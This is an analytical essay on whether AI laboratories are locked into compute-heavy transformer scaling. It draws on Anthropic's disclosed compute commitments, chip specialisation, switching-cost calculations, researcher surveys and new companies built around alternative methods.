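The richest laboratories could afford to try almost any method, but they have also committed to paying for vast amounts of the kind of compute they use now, and they would owe that money even if a better method had no use for that compute. Such investment is one of David's three conditions, and AI companies clearly meet it. It is less clear which part of current practice the investment makes hard to change. A data centre might commit its owner to the transformer, to chips that multiply matrices, or only to using a great deal of electricity.

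### What the money buys

Anthropic's plans are the easiest to examine because it had to publish a prospectus (Form S-1) before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports commitments of about $895.4 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure. That is roughly 13 times the company's annualized third-quarter revenue. In September, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, largely under contracts that Anthropic couldn't cancel. The $895.4 billion total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in other compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

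Very little of this money seems to pay for anything that only a transformer can use. The buildings, electricity and cooling would serve almost any kind of computer. The chips are more specialised, but Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that decides which jobs run on which chips. All these chips multiply matrices quickly, which is mostly what hybrid models, diffusion models and the xLSTM need, so computing power bought under the same contracts could run any of these models. A spiking network would waste most of the chips but could still use the buildings and the power.

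The contracts may still encourage reliance on scale. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for much of its contracted cloud computing even if it doesn't use it, while many of its customers can leave at short notice. If a laboratory has committed $10 billion to a year's compute and then finds a method that gets the same results with a tenth as much, it still owes the full $10 billion. It gains only if it can use the spare compute, for instance to train a larger model or serve more customers. A method that stopped improving with extra compute would therefore appeal less to this laboratory than to a newcomer without contracts.

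At present this bias is probably weak, because Anthropic is short of compute and would welcome a method that freed most of it. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at a significantly higher cost than under its multi-year contracts. The industry analyst Nick Patience cites a November survey in which 62 percent of companies using Claude said usage limits or a lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days.

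Anthropic could also redirect much of its compute without reducing service to customers. According to Downing (2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*), the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers.

### How long the commitments last

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) describes a later amendment to the prospectus, with a new total of $900.9 billion in compute commitments. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026 and about half after 2030. The terms vary a lot between deals.

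| Commitment | Approximate size | Length and ways out |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Runs to 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period |
| Nscale | $45 billion | Six years, and part depends on Nscale finding finance |
| Leased chips in Anthropic's own data-centre programme | $125.2 billion | Five years |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Anthropic may end it because Lambda missed a deadline |

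The Nscale figure is from Hsiao (2026), *Anthropic reportedly commits US$45 billion to Nscale for AI computing capacity*. Willison (2026) quotes the notice period from SpaceX's prospectus, which describes its first deal with Anthropic, worth $1.25 billion a month. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, put the combined deals at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity.

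About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24 percent, carries termination rights or depends on conditions such as a supplier getting finance or permits. Anthropic isn't free to cancel all of that amount, because some of the conditions mean only that the supplier may fail to deliver. Almost all of it would fall due after September 2027, so the rights and conditions make little difference to what Anthropic owes before then.

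Anthropic has kept more freedom over chips than over buildings. Cape Fear Advisors note that Anthropic secures space early for its own data-centre programme but defers commitments to particular chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain." This lets it pay for space that almost any method could use before choosing chips that might suit only one. Anthropic would have less reason to wait if it expected to use the same hardware indefinitely.

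Chips also don't last long compared with the longest contracts. Cloud companies usually depreciate servers over about five or six years. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, a five-year-old chip does less than a fifth of the work of a new one bought for the same price. The existing stock matters even less because sales are growing. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, about 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold is less than a year old. If every buyer switched to a new kind of chip tomorrow and sales kept growing at the same rate, today's chips would make up 40 percent of the total after one year and 16 percent after two.

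A new chip takes two to three years to develop, and factories then have to produce it in quantity, so nobody could switch quickly. Still, the stock of old chips seems to be a smaller obstacle in AI than in industries whose equipment lasts for decades. Promises to buy future capacity may be a bigger obstacle, mainly when the buyer has already agreed on the type of chip.

### How debt could slow a switch

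Companies have borrowed heavily to build AI infrastructure, and the Bank of England has warned about the risks of debt-financed investment in AI. Debt can prevent a switch to another method even when everyone knows the switch is worthwhile. For example, a data-centre company might owe $80 billion and, after a change of method, have equipment worth only $50 billion. Converting the equipment would cost $10 billion and raise its value by $20 billion. New shareholders would refuse to pay for the conversion, because the company would then be worth $70 billion, all of which would belong to the lenders. Economists call this debt overhang. The lenders could solve the problem by accepting less than they are owed, but with many lenders that takes time.

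The risk is greatest among smaller suppliers. Patience reports that the unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, yield around 15 percent, a sign that investors see a real chance of default. But such suppliers don't choose AI methods. Their customers could switch methods and leave the suppliers and their lenders with the loss. Tighter credit could even make a switch more likely, because laboratories that could no longer finance larger data centres would have a strong reason to look for methods that need less compute.

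### When a laboratory should switch

A simple rule brings these costs together. A laboratory should switch if:

extra value of the new method > lost capital + porting cost + cost of delay

Lost capital is the cost of replacing equipment that the new method can't use. The original price doesn't matter, because the laboratory can't recover it whichever method it uses. Porting means rewriting software for the new method or new chips. Delay costs money because competitors improve their models while the laboratory learns to use the new method.

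For the owner of a $100 billion cluster, switching might cost $2 billion in porting and $15 billion in delay. These numbers are illustrative but not absurd. Two billion dollars would pay 4,000 engineers $500,000 each for a year, and $15 billion is slightly less than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

| Situation | Lost capital | Porting | Delay | Switching cost | Compute-equivalent gain needed |
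|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method can use 90% of the cluster | $10 billion | $2 billion | $15 billion | $27 billion | 1.27 |
| New method can use 20% of the cluster | $80 billion | $2 billion | $15 billion | $97 billion | 1.97 |
| Equipment needs replacing anyway | 0 | $2 billion | $15 billion | $17 billion | 1.17 |

The last column assumes that a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 is worth $100 billion, because it lets one cluster do the work of two and the laboratory would otherwise have bought the second. On that assumption, a method that doubled efficiency would be worth adopting even if it wasted 80 percent of the equipment. A hybrid model can use nearly the whole cluster, so its threshold is also about 1.17. Olmo Hybrid's gains of roughly 1.5 and 2 would be well above that if they held at frontier scale, which may be why developers adopted hybrids despite the poor software.

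The rule probably understates the case for switching, since a laboratory pays to port a better method only once but can use it in every later cluster. However, rivals may copy the method within months, leaving the laboratory with all the costs and only part of the benefit.

Uncertainty about a new method also affects whether switching is worthwhile. Suppose a method has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $200 billion and is otherwise useless. Its expected value is $20 billion, so a laboratory that had to switch at once should refuse, even if it could reuse 90 percent of its cluster. But if the laboratory can first run a convincing trial that costs $1 billion, and switch only if the method works, its expected profit is $16.3 billion if it can reuse 90 percent of the cluster and $9.3 billion if it can reuse 20 percent.

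Money already spent on equipment is a good explanation for why a laboratory is slow to adopt a proven method, but not for why nobody has tested the method, because a trial is worth paying for whether or not the laboratory already owns equipment. The exception is a method that shows its value only after years of refinement or at a scale where a trial costs tens of billions.

### Chips built only for transformers

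How much of its cluster a laboratory can reuse after switching methods depends mostly on the chips. A GPU can run any program, but it runs some far more slowly than others. Two Google DeepMind writers say in a piece for SIGARCH that engineers respond by reducing every task to a chain of matrix multiplications, which the chips and their software already handle well. They warn that nobody has shown that everything intelligence requires can be reduced in this way.

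One example is the fast feedforward network. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by all of its weights. A fast feedforward layer arranges the weights in a tree, and each input takes one branch at every fork. If the tree ends in 1,024 small blocks of weights, an input reaches one of them after ten forks, and the network can skip the other 1,023. But different inputs take different branches, which GPUs handle inefficiently, so much of the theoretical saving can disappear on existing chips.

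Some companies have gone much further in specializing their chips. In 2024 the American start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip with the transformer's operations built into its circuits. Etched claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips would replace 160 of Nvidia's H100s. It also said the chip could not run convolutional or recurrent networks. Removing the circuits that make a chip flexible leaves more room for arithmetic, so some advantage is plausible even if the claim was optimistic.

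Customers could sensibly buy such chips even if they expected the field to change. Suppose a specialised chip does three times as much work per dollar as a GPU, both last five years, and each year there is a 20 percent chance that the field moves to designs the specialised chip can't run. The specialised chip would be useful for 3.4 years on average, so over its life it would do about twice as much work per dollar as the GPU. It would still do slightly more if the annual chance were 50 percent. But once companies had filled their data centres with these chips, a new method that the chips couldn't run would have to be good enough to justify losing closer to $80 billion than $10 billion on each $100 billion cluster.

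The chip's designer takes a bigger risk than the customer, because the chip takes two or three years to develop and its design must still be useful when it goes on sale. For example, few new open-weight models still use full attention in every layer, so a chip designed around full attention would already be out of date for most of them unless its designers had allowed for other kinds of layer.

The SIGARCH post favors a compromise in which designers add flexibility to chips that are already successful. Its example is YouTube's video-processing chip, which handles in hardware only the parts of the job that need a lot of computation and rarely change. In AI, matrix multiplication meets both conditions, but the exact form of attention clearly changes too often to meet the second. The post also gives the case for concentrating on one kind of hardware, where every improvement benefits everyone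 and ideas compete on more equal terms. That argument works for ideas that use matrix multiplication. Other ideas face a circular problem that the post describes, in which nobody uses an unusual kind of chip because it lacks support, and it lacks support because nobody uses it.

### Software and tuning knowledge

Most AI researchers write their models in a framework such as PyTorch instead of programming chips directly. The framework breaks a model into standard operations and runs each one using a small program called a kernel. On Nvidia's chips, engineers usually write kernels in CUDA or take them from Nvidia's libraries. The framework also computes the gradients for backpropagation automatically, so a researcher can change a network's design in a few lines of code and start training it soon after.

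Good kernels make programs much faster. In *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance* (2022), the programmer Simon Boehm started with a simple matrix-multiplication program that ran at 1.3 percent of the speed of Nvidia's library on the same chip. Over ten versions, he raised that to about 94 percent, mostly by changing how the program moved numbers through memory. A new method that relies on an operation nobody has tuned could therefore look dozens of times slower than it needs to be. But Boehm did the work alone, so a missing kernel is a barrier that a skilled person can remove.

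CUDA ties people to Nvidia more than to any method. Google trains its models on its own chips, and Anthropic divides its work among several suppliers. Building the software that makes this possible took "years of significant investment", according to the prospectus. A laboratory with $17 billion in quarterly revenue can afford that, but a university group generally can't, so it uses whatever Nvidia supports.

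Moving a transformer from one chip to another is also easier than moving to a new method. Engineers who port a model can check their work by comparing the outputs on the old and new chips, but with a new method they have no correct output to compare against. If a training run goes badly, the cause may be a programming error, a poor learning rate or a flaw in the idea, and only experience with the method helps to tell which. Researchers have years of such experience with transformers, much of it about what to try when training becomes unstable. This knowledge is in researchers' memories and private company notes as well as in papers. MiniMax had trouble both with the tools for linear attention and with judging the method's hidden weaknesses.

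### Whether coding agents make switching cheaper

AI agents that write software could remove part of this barrier. They are well suited to writing kernels because they can generate hundreds of versions and automatically test each one for correctness and speed. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had made one matrix-multiplication kernel 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

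*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* describes a change in software engineering that could reduce switching costs more generally. Engineers increasingly write a specification of what a program should do, and agents write the code and test it against the specification, so the code becomes an intermediate product that agents can replace. If a laboratory's lasting assets are its specifications and tests, it can have agents write a new implementation for a different chip, and its old CUDA code becomes a much smaller barrier to switching. The chapter emphasizes a less hopeful prospect, that new path dependencies will form around whoever controls the AI systems that produce the software.

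In the switching example, however, even if agents reduced the porting cost to zero, the totals would fall only from $27 billion to $25 billion and from $97 billion to $95 billion. If agents also cut the cost of delay from $15 billion to $5 billion, the totals would be $15 billion and $85 billion. The largest savings would therefore come from learning to use a new method sooner, and they would matter most where the laboratory could keep its chips. Agents can shorten programming and analysis, but not a three-month training run.

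For a small group with no cluster of its own, the main barriers to switching are software and expertise. Coding agents could greatly lower these barriers. They may affect who can test alternative methods more than which methods the largest laboratories adopt.

Agents could also increase the relative advantage of familiar methods. Language models learn from existing code, which contains far more PyTorch than any experimental framework. Suppose a typical project takes 100 days with standard tools and 200 days with an unusual method, and agents speed up the first tenfold but the second only threefold. The projects would then take 10 and 67 days. The unusual method would take a third of the time it did before, but a researcher who tried it would give up almost seven standard projects instead of two, so career incentives would favour the standard method more strongly. The outcome depends on how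 well agents handle unfamiliar tools, which may improve quickly where a program can check their work.

### Automated research and existing paradigms

Agents could choose experiments as well as program them. Suppose an AI system designed a laboratory's experiments, drew the conclusions, and needed half as much compute as human experts to answer each question. The laboratory could then test more long shots, or it could use all the compute it saved to refine transformers. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, fears that science in general will mostly use AI to refine existing approaches. Mabrok argues that scientists always take whichever step most improves their current theories and so can get stuck in a local minimum, much as Bourlard said of speech researchers. If people use AI mainly to speed up work within existing frameworks, those frameworks become more productive,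 and abandoning them means giving up more.

Mabrok also gives reasons for optimism. An AI system has no career to protect and no doctorate in a particular technique. Its training data include abandoned ideas as well as successful ones, and it could match these with current problems far more thoroughly than any person. Mabrok proposes building systems to do this matching, including some that translate results between mathematical languages.

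Both arguments are largely speculative. Mabrok asserts that most current uses of AI in science reinforce existing paradigms but gives no count of those uses, and the claim that AI escapes human biases is hard to accept without evidence. A model trained on papers that dismiss an idea may well learn to dismiss it too. It also works on the goals that people set, so a laboratory that rewards its agents for lowering a transformer's error this month will get better transformers, even if the agents are unbiased.

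The pessimistic argument is stronger for methods whose early results are poor. An efficient experimenter drops unpromising ideas early, which saves compute when early results predict later ones. But the same habit would lead it to reject an idea like neural networks for speech in the 1990s, which needed years of work and much faster computers. Getting quick answers from experiments is a different skill from recognising when a poor early result deserves more patience. However, automation also makes it easier to be patient. If refining a neglected method once took a dozen people ten years and agents could do it in a few months, a laboratory could give the method a fair trial without anyone risking their career.

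### Do cloud companies keep AI large?

Some critics think that business interests, more than technical barriers, keep AI compute-intensive. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that there are many ways to build AI, some more efficient. She thinks it is no coincidence that the industry "locked into this large-scale AI paradigm" while companies with cloud businesses dominated the laboratories. Those companies can afford large models more easily than smaller competitors can.

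Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of AI Now, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that the AI advances of the 2010s came mostly from concentrated data and computing power. She wrote that large technology companies promoted this kind of AI because they already controlled both.

Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors all at once. When a cloud company invests in a laboratory that then rents its data centres, part of the investment comes back as revenue. Such an investor has less reason than others to ask whether the laboratory could manage with less compute.

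But cloud companies can also profit from methods that use less compute. If a new method halves the compute needed for each answer and customers ask for three times as many answers, the cloud company sells 50 percent more compute. If they ask for only one and a half times as many, it sells 25 percent less. Recent demand looks more like the first case. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, yet its total revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Better models and new customers could account for much of that rise, so it is only weak evidence about how customers respond to price.

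Cloud companies also compete with one another, so one that found a method needing half as much compute could undercut the rest or serve twice as many customers with its existing data centres. Google has for years developed chips and methods to lower its own costs, which suggests that it is not trying to keep AI expensive.

The critics' argument is more convincing for two kinds of method. If a method worked well on a laptop or phone, customers would stop renting compute, however much they used the method. If a method hardly improved with extra compute, large companies would lose their advantage over small ones. A cloud company would have good reason not to fund research into either, though it couldn't easily stop others from pursuing it.

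If the best methods need a lot of compute, companies that own compute will dominate AI whether or not they influenced the choice of method. OpenAI's history fits this, because it decided to scale up before a cloud company became its main backer. In March 2019 it changed its legal structure so that it could raise the billions it expected to need, partly for cloud computing. Microsoft made its first $1 billion investment four months later.

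Developers outside the cloud business also train large transformers. A hedge fund finances DeepSeek, and Meituan's main business is delivery. Both companies may have copied the leaders because that was the safest way to catch up. But they had no cloud revenue to protect, and the shortage of advanced chips in China gave them a strong reason to choose a different method.

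## Surveys, public statements and departures from leading laboratories

People who build AI systems can say why they use the methods they do. If most of them doubted the dominant method and used it only because everyone else did, that would suggest lock-in rather than preference.

Researchers who doubt the standard method but stay with it only because others do have a coordination problem. Suppose a project using the standard method is worth 10 to a researcher. A project using a rival method is worth 4 if the researcher works alone, but 14 if enough colleagues also switch, because they would share tools and review one another's papers. The researcher should switch only if the chance that enough colleagues will do so is above 60 percent. If everyone puts that chance at 50 percent, nobody switches, even though all of them would gain by switching together. A survey meant to detect this problem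 therefore has to cover both what researchers think of a method and what they think their colleagues believe.

### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree. The results cover 327 people who had co-written at least two papers published at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 percent of the researchers who met that standard. Nearly three quarters worked in academia, and 58 percent were in the United States.

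| Statement, in short | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough for any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field should draw more on other sciences | 82% | 53% |

Respondents clearly overestimated their colleagues' enthusiasm for scale, and such mistakes can prolong a coordination problem. Michael and colleagues point out that early-career researchers may avoid an important topic if they believe the community doesn't value it and reviewers would reject their work.

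But respondents already expected, on average, that 58 percent would agree that "the field focuses too much on scaling up machine learning models." Most of them probably knew that the complaint was popular, so ignorance of one another's views can't fully explain why the field kept scaling. Their guesses were much less accurate on whether scaling would be enough, but there the survey used an extreme statement, that existing techniques would practically solve any important problem in the field with the compute and data that could exist this century. A researcher could reject that and still think scaling was the most useful thing to do next.

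Michael and colleagues also ask why there is so little interdisciplinary work if 82 percent want more of it. They suggest that few people may know how to get results from it. If so, researchers would be using the methods that work while wishing for better ones, rather than waiting for one another.

Some respondents who object to scale may be objecting to the companies that can afford it. Respondents who thought private firms had too much influence also tended to think the field was too focused on scale, with a correlation of 0.43, the strongest between any two topics in the survey. Among academics, 82 percent thought firms had too much influence, compared with 58 percent of respondents in industry. Most of these academics could not have trained frontier models, so their answers are weak evidence of whether the people who do train them have private doubts about scale.

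### Doubts about reaching general intelligence

In the most widely quoted survey since then, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) questioned 475 people for a report on the future of the field. About 67 percent were mainly affiliated with universities and 19 percent with corporate research. According to TechSpot, 76 percent thought that adding compute and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work.

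The survey question was about "scaling up current AI approaches" in general, although Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presents it as a question about language models. Respondents also chose which parts of the survey to answer. Just over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other embodied systems, so the 76 percent figure may be based on answers from far fewer than 475 people.

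Researchers can doubt that scaling will reach AGI and still prefer it to the alternatives. Suppose a researcher gives scaling a 20 percent chance of reaching AGI and the best alternative a 5 percent chance. They would tick "unlikely" but would still be right to work on scaling. If the whole field held these views, survey results would seem to show that researchers had lost faith in scaling, even though they all thought it the most promising method.

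Many researchers aren't aiming for AGI. TechSpot reports that 77 percent of respondents to AAAI's survey put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers in fields from machine learning to neuroscience and found that developing intelligent systems was a research goal for only 16.2 percent. Someone who uses a transformer to translate medical records need not drop it just because it won't lead to general intelligence.

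AAAI's questions on reasoning are more directly about methods. Of those who answered them, 62 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. But 79 percent of the people who took this part of the survey said reasoning was relevant to their own research. Many of them may already be working on the approach they recommend, so the result may not show support for a neglected one.

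### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Expert opinion on AI goes out of date quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasts, compares two surveys that asked when machines would have an even chance of matching people at most tasks. The median answer was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the survey a year later. According to the review, researchers who are optimistic about the field may be more likely to take part, and different wordings of a question produce substantially different answers.

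In a 2025 survey described in the same review, a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30 percent or less. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI model Claude. A 30 percent forecast now looks much too cautious, though a single event can't refute it. The result counts less against the AAAI respondents who wanted symbolic techniques, because the proof is in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step.

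The 2025 survey is part of a continuing project described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the project's first three rounds and explained their forecasts in writing. In the eighth round, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts were also asked which factors would enable or block AGI. Their answers bear more directly on lock-in than forecast dates do, but an expert who thinks a crucial idea is missing may still have no better method to work on today.

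Another 2026 survey, which Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, asked foreign policy experts. It found that 46 percent expect frontier AI to remain in a few hands in 2035, while 54 percent expect it to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Brandt and Segal think the two groups probably disagree about whether scaling laws will hold. The survey also found that 64 percent think poorer countries would benefit meaningfully only if AI moved away from methods that need enormous compute. These experts don't choose AI methods, so their answers show what governments may expect or want, not why laboratories choose the methods they do.

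### Researchers who say the field is stuck

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organise AAAI's report, makes the lock-in argument most directly. He told Live Science in 2025 that AI companies, which owe investors hundreds of billions of dollars, have invested too much to admit a mistake and spend several years out of the market, "so all they can do is double down."

A company would also invest more in scaling if scaling were working. Russell believed it mostly wasn't, and that gains since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". The article also reported that some respondents thought progress had stalled, citing GPT-5's failure to appear. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising since. Russell's other objection, that these networks need enormous size to represent some concepts even approximately, could still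 be right, but it doesn't explain why companies would be unable to switch to other methods.

Other critics object to different parts of the current approach. In February 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs", as Fortune (2025) reported. Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025 that language models learn by imitating what people say rather than from the consequences of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake language models. He objects to how models learn, and that objection is compatible with using more compute.

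In October 2025 Llion Jones, a co-inventor of the transformer and co-founder of the Tokyo company Sakana AI, told a TED AI audience that he was sick of transformers and was spending much less time on them. He blamed investor pressure and researchers' fear that a rival would publish first, both of which favour safe projects. He also suggested that people would search harder for something better if the transformer worked less well, which is closer to a preference for the transformer than to lock-in.

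In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever told the Dwarkesh Podcast that an age of scaling had lasted from about 2020 to 2025 and the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. Sutskever had helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, and was by then running another company, Safe Superintelligence. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would by itself transform AI, but didn't suggest that researchers could do without large amounts of compute.

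Those who defend scaling mostly answer with predictions. Fortune quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who wrote in a February 2025 post that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said AGI could arrive as early as 2026. None of the models in Hong's 2026 work tests met the standard for an employee, so Amodei's earliest date looks too soon by that measure.

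Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, defended scaling more carefully in December 2025. He said that laboratories must push it as far as it will go because it will be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it, though he thought one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary. Sutskever could accept most of that. They differ mainly on how to divide effort between scaling and new ideas, and a survey question about whether scaling alone will be enough can't measure that disagreement.

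People on both sides also have a financial interest in being believed. Fortune notes that forecasts like Altman's help to justify enormous spending on hardware. A founder raising money for a new method has to persuade investors that the leaders have missed something. Scientific societies have interests too. In a submission to the US government, AAAI (2025) recommends that research funding cultivate "many different approaches, not just the most prominent or popular", and points out that neural networks were once underappreciated. The advice may well be good, but AAAI's members would receive some of the money.

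### A change of mind at OpenAI

Jerry Tworek's testimony is more informative than most because he had previously argued the opposite. At OpenAI, he was a leading believer in reinforcement learning, and in 2024 he thought that scaling it up might produce AGI in 2025. When he left in January 2026, he said he wanted to explore kinds of research that were hard to do at OpenAI. He then founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models.

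机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese AI news outlet's article about an interview with the two founders, explains what changed Tworek's mind. Models' test scores kept rising, but the gains didn't fully carry over to real work. Tworek came to see training tasks and tests as much the same thing, since researchers train a model on the skills they want and then test it on similar problems. Users' problems are vaguer and keep changing. When a model fails on them, staff have to collect examples and retrain it, because it doesn't learn from the failure by itself.

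Existing models can adapt after release in two ways, and Tworek finds both inadequate. A model can use information in its prompt, but space is limited and the model loses the information when the session ends. Developers can also keep adjusting the weights, but this takes a lot of data and can damage skills the model already has, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Core Automation aims to build the ability to learn into the architecture, so that a model can retain new experience without losing old skills.

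Anil adds that a transformer has too few steps of calculation, since information passes through only a few dozen to about a hundred layers before the model produces a token. Reasoning models get around this by writing out intermediate steps, which gives them more passes through the network, but only one token at a time. Anil regards this as a patch for a weakness in the architecture.

The two founders say the next architecture need not discard the transformer entirely, and Anil insists that a design has no practical value if it can't run efficiently on real hardware. Hooker's hardware lottery therefore affects even a company that set out to leave the mainstream. Its founders will question the architecture and the way models learn, but they will pass over ideas that current chips run badly.

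Tworek's departure can support either explanation. As the preference explanation predicts, he changed his view of a method and moved within about two years, without waiting for the rest of the field. But he apparently had to leave OpenAI to do it. OpenAI may have judged the research less promising than its existing work, or it may have been unable to spare people from its next release.

### What the new companies leave behind

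Several other well-known researchers left large companies in 2025 and 2026, and some outsiders have started firms around alternative methods. Some of these methods are much further from current practice than others.

| Company | Main change | Does it still need large compute? |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | What the network learns to predict | Probably |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | Models of space instead of text | Probably |
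| Core Automation (Tworek, Anil) | Architecture, and learning after release | Probably, though it aims to use compute better |
| Pathway | Architecture, perhaps reliance on scale | Much less, if its small models prove general |
| Accelerated Understanding | Architecture, for physics instead of language | Yes |
| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean) | Automated experiments | Yes |

LeCun left Meta in 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris. The company raised about $1 billion in March 2026. World Labs, the San Francisco company founded by computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, had raised a similar amount a month earlier. Both companies build world models. O'Brien (2026), in *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*, quotes LeCun's definition of a world model as something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". In LeCun's approach,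 a network learns to predict an abstract summary of what comes next rather than each word or pixel. Li writes that world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time", as language models learn the statistical structure of text.

Both companies have changed direction, but mostly in what their models learn about. They still train neural networks, and their compute needs are unlikely to be small because video contains much more raw data than text. Kindred Ventures, a venture capital firm, has invested in a different kind of hardware by backing Extropic, which designs chips suited to world models.

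Pathway departs further from current methods. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, says in *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026) that the company began work on new architectures because transformers handle time badly and don't learn from experience. Pathway wants models to reason in their internal states instead of writing their reasoning out. Its BDH model has only 150 million weights, and the company presents lower running costs as one of its main advantages. Pathway has tested the model on ARC-AGI, the same family of grid puzzles that the Tiny Recursive Model was built for. If BDH also did well on a broad range of work, it would be evidence against the necessity explanation, but success on puzzles alone would not go beyond what tiny models have already achieved.

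The company Accelerated Understanding has dropped the transformer but still relies on large compute. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor, and Benedikt Jenik, an engineer, unveiled its model in August 2026. The model uses neural operators, networks that learn to turn one continuous pattern into another, such as today's air temperatures into tomorrow's. AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026) reports that in tests the model took in five trillion pieces of data in a single prompt, about five million times as much as leading language models can usually handle. The company develops and runs the model on clusters that its partners supply.

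Anandkumar and Jenik could have had much more conventional backing. An investor had discussed offering them a 35 percent stake to lead Project Prometheus, a company supported by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, with over $2 billion in planned financing. Prometheus went on to raise $12 billion in June 2026 without them. Anandkumar won't discuss Accelerated Understanding's own funding. She says Nvidia's Jensen Huang encouraged her to pursue the idea, though a new architecture that needs large clusters would pose little threat to a chip company.

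### The largest departure keeps to the path

In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after nearly 27 years to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. The company had raised a $1.2 billion seed round by 2 December, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026). Discovery Loop aims to build AI that proposes experiments, runs them, judges the results and decides what to try next.

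*“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业* (刘, 2026) reports on Jeff Dean's first public appearance after leaving Google. Asked what he could do outside Google that he couldn't do inside it, Dean said that everyone in a small company can focus on one thing. He did not say that Google was stuck on the wrong method. He also said that cloud computing now lets a small, well-funded team get the kind of computing power that only companies like Google used to have.

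Discovery Loop will first use its system to improve its own machine-learning algorithms. The system could discover something quite unlike a transformer or become very good at refining transformers. Le acknowledges that current models are still weak at generating original ideas worth trying, so people will help with that at first. The company will use a lot of compute whatever the system finds, because its plan depends on running many experiments at once.

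Google tried to keep the founders and then became an investor. 凤凰网's *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026) adds that Google will provide early computing power and collaborate on research. This doesn't fit well with the idea that large companies can't justify looking beyond what they already do. The investment is also a cheap way for Google to keep a stake in whatever the founders discover.

### Who can leave

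These departures are strong evidence against the claim that nobody can leave. Investors have put billions of dollars into companies whose founders think the leading laboratories are missing something, and the founders didn't need the rest of the field to move with them. A company can also solve part of the coordination problem by hiring 50 people to work on a method together, so that each has colleagues and shared tools from the start.

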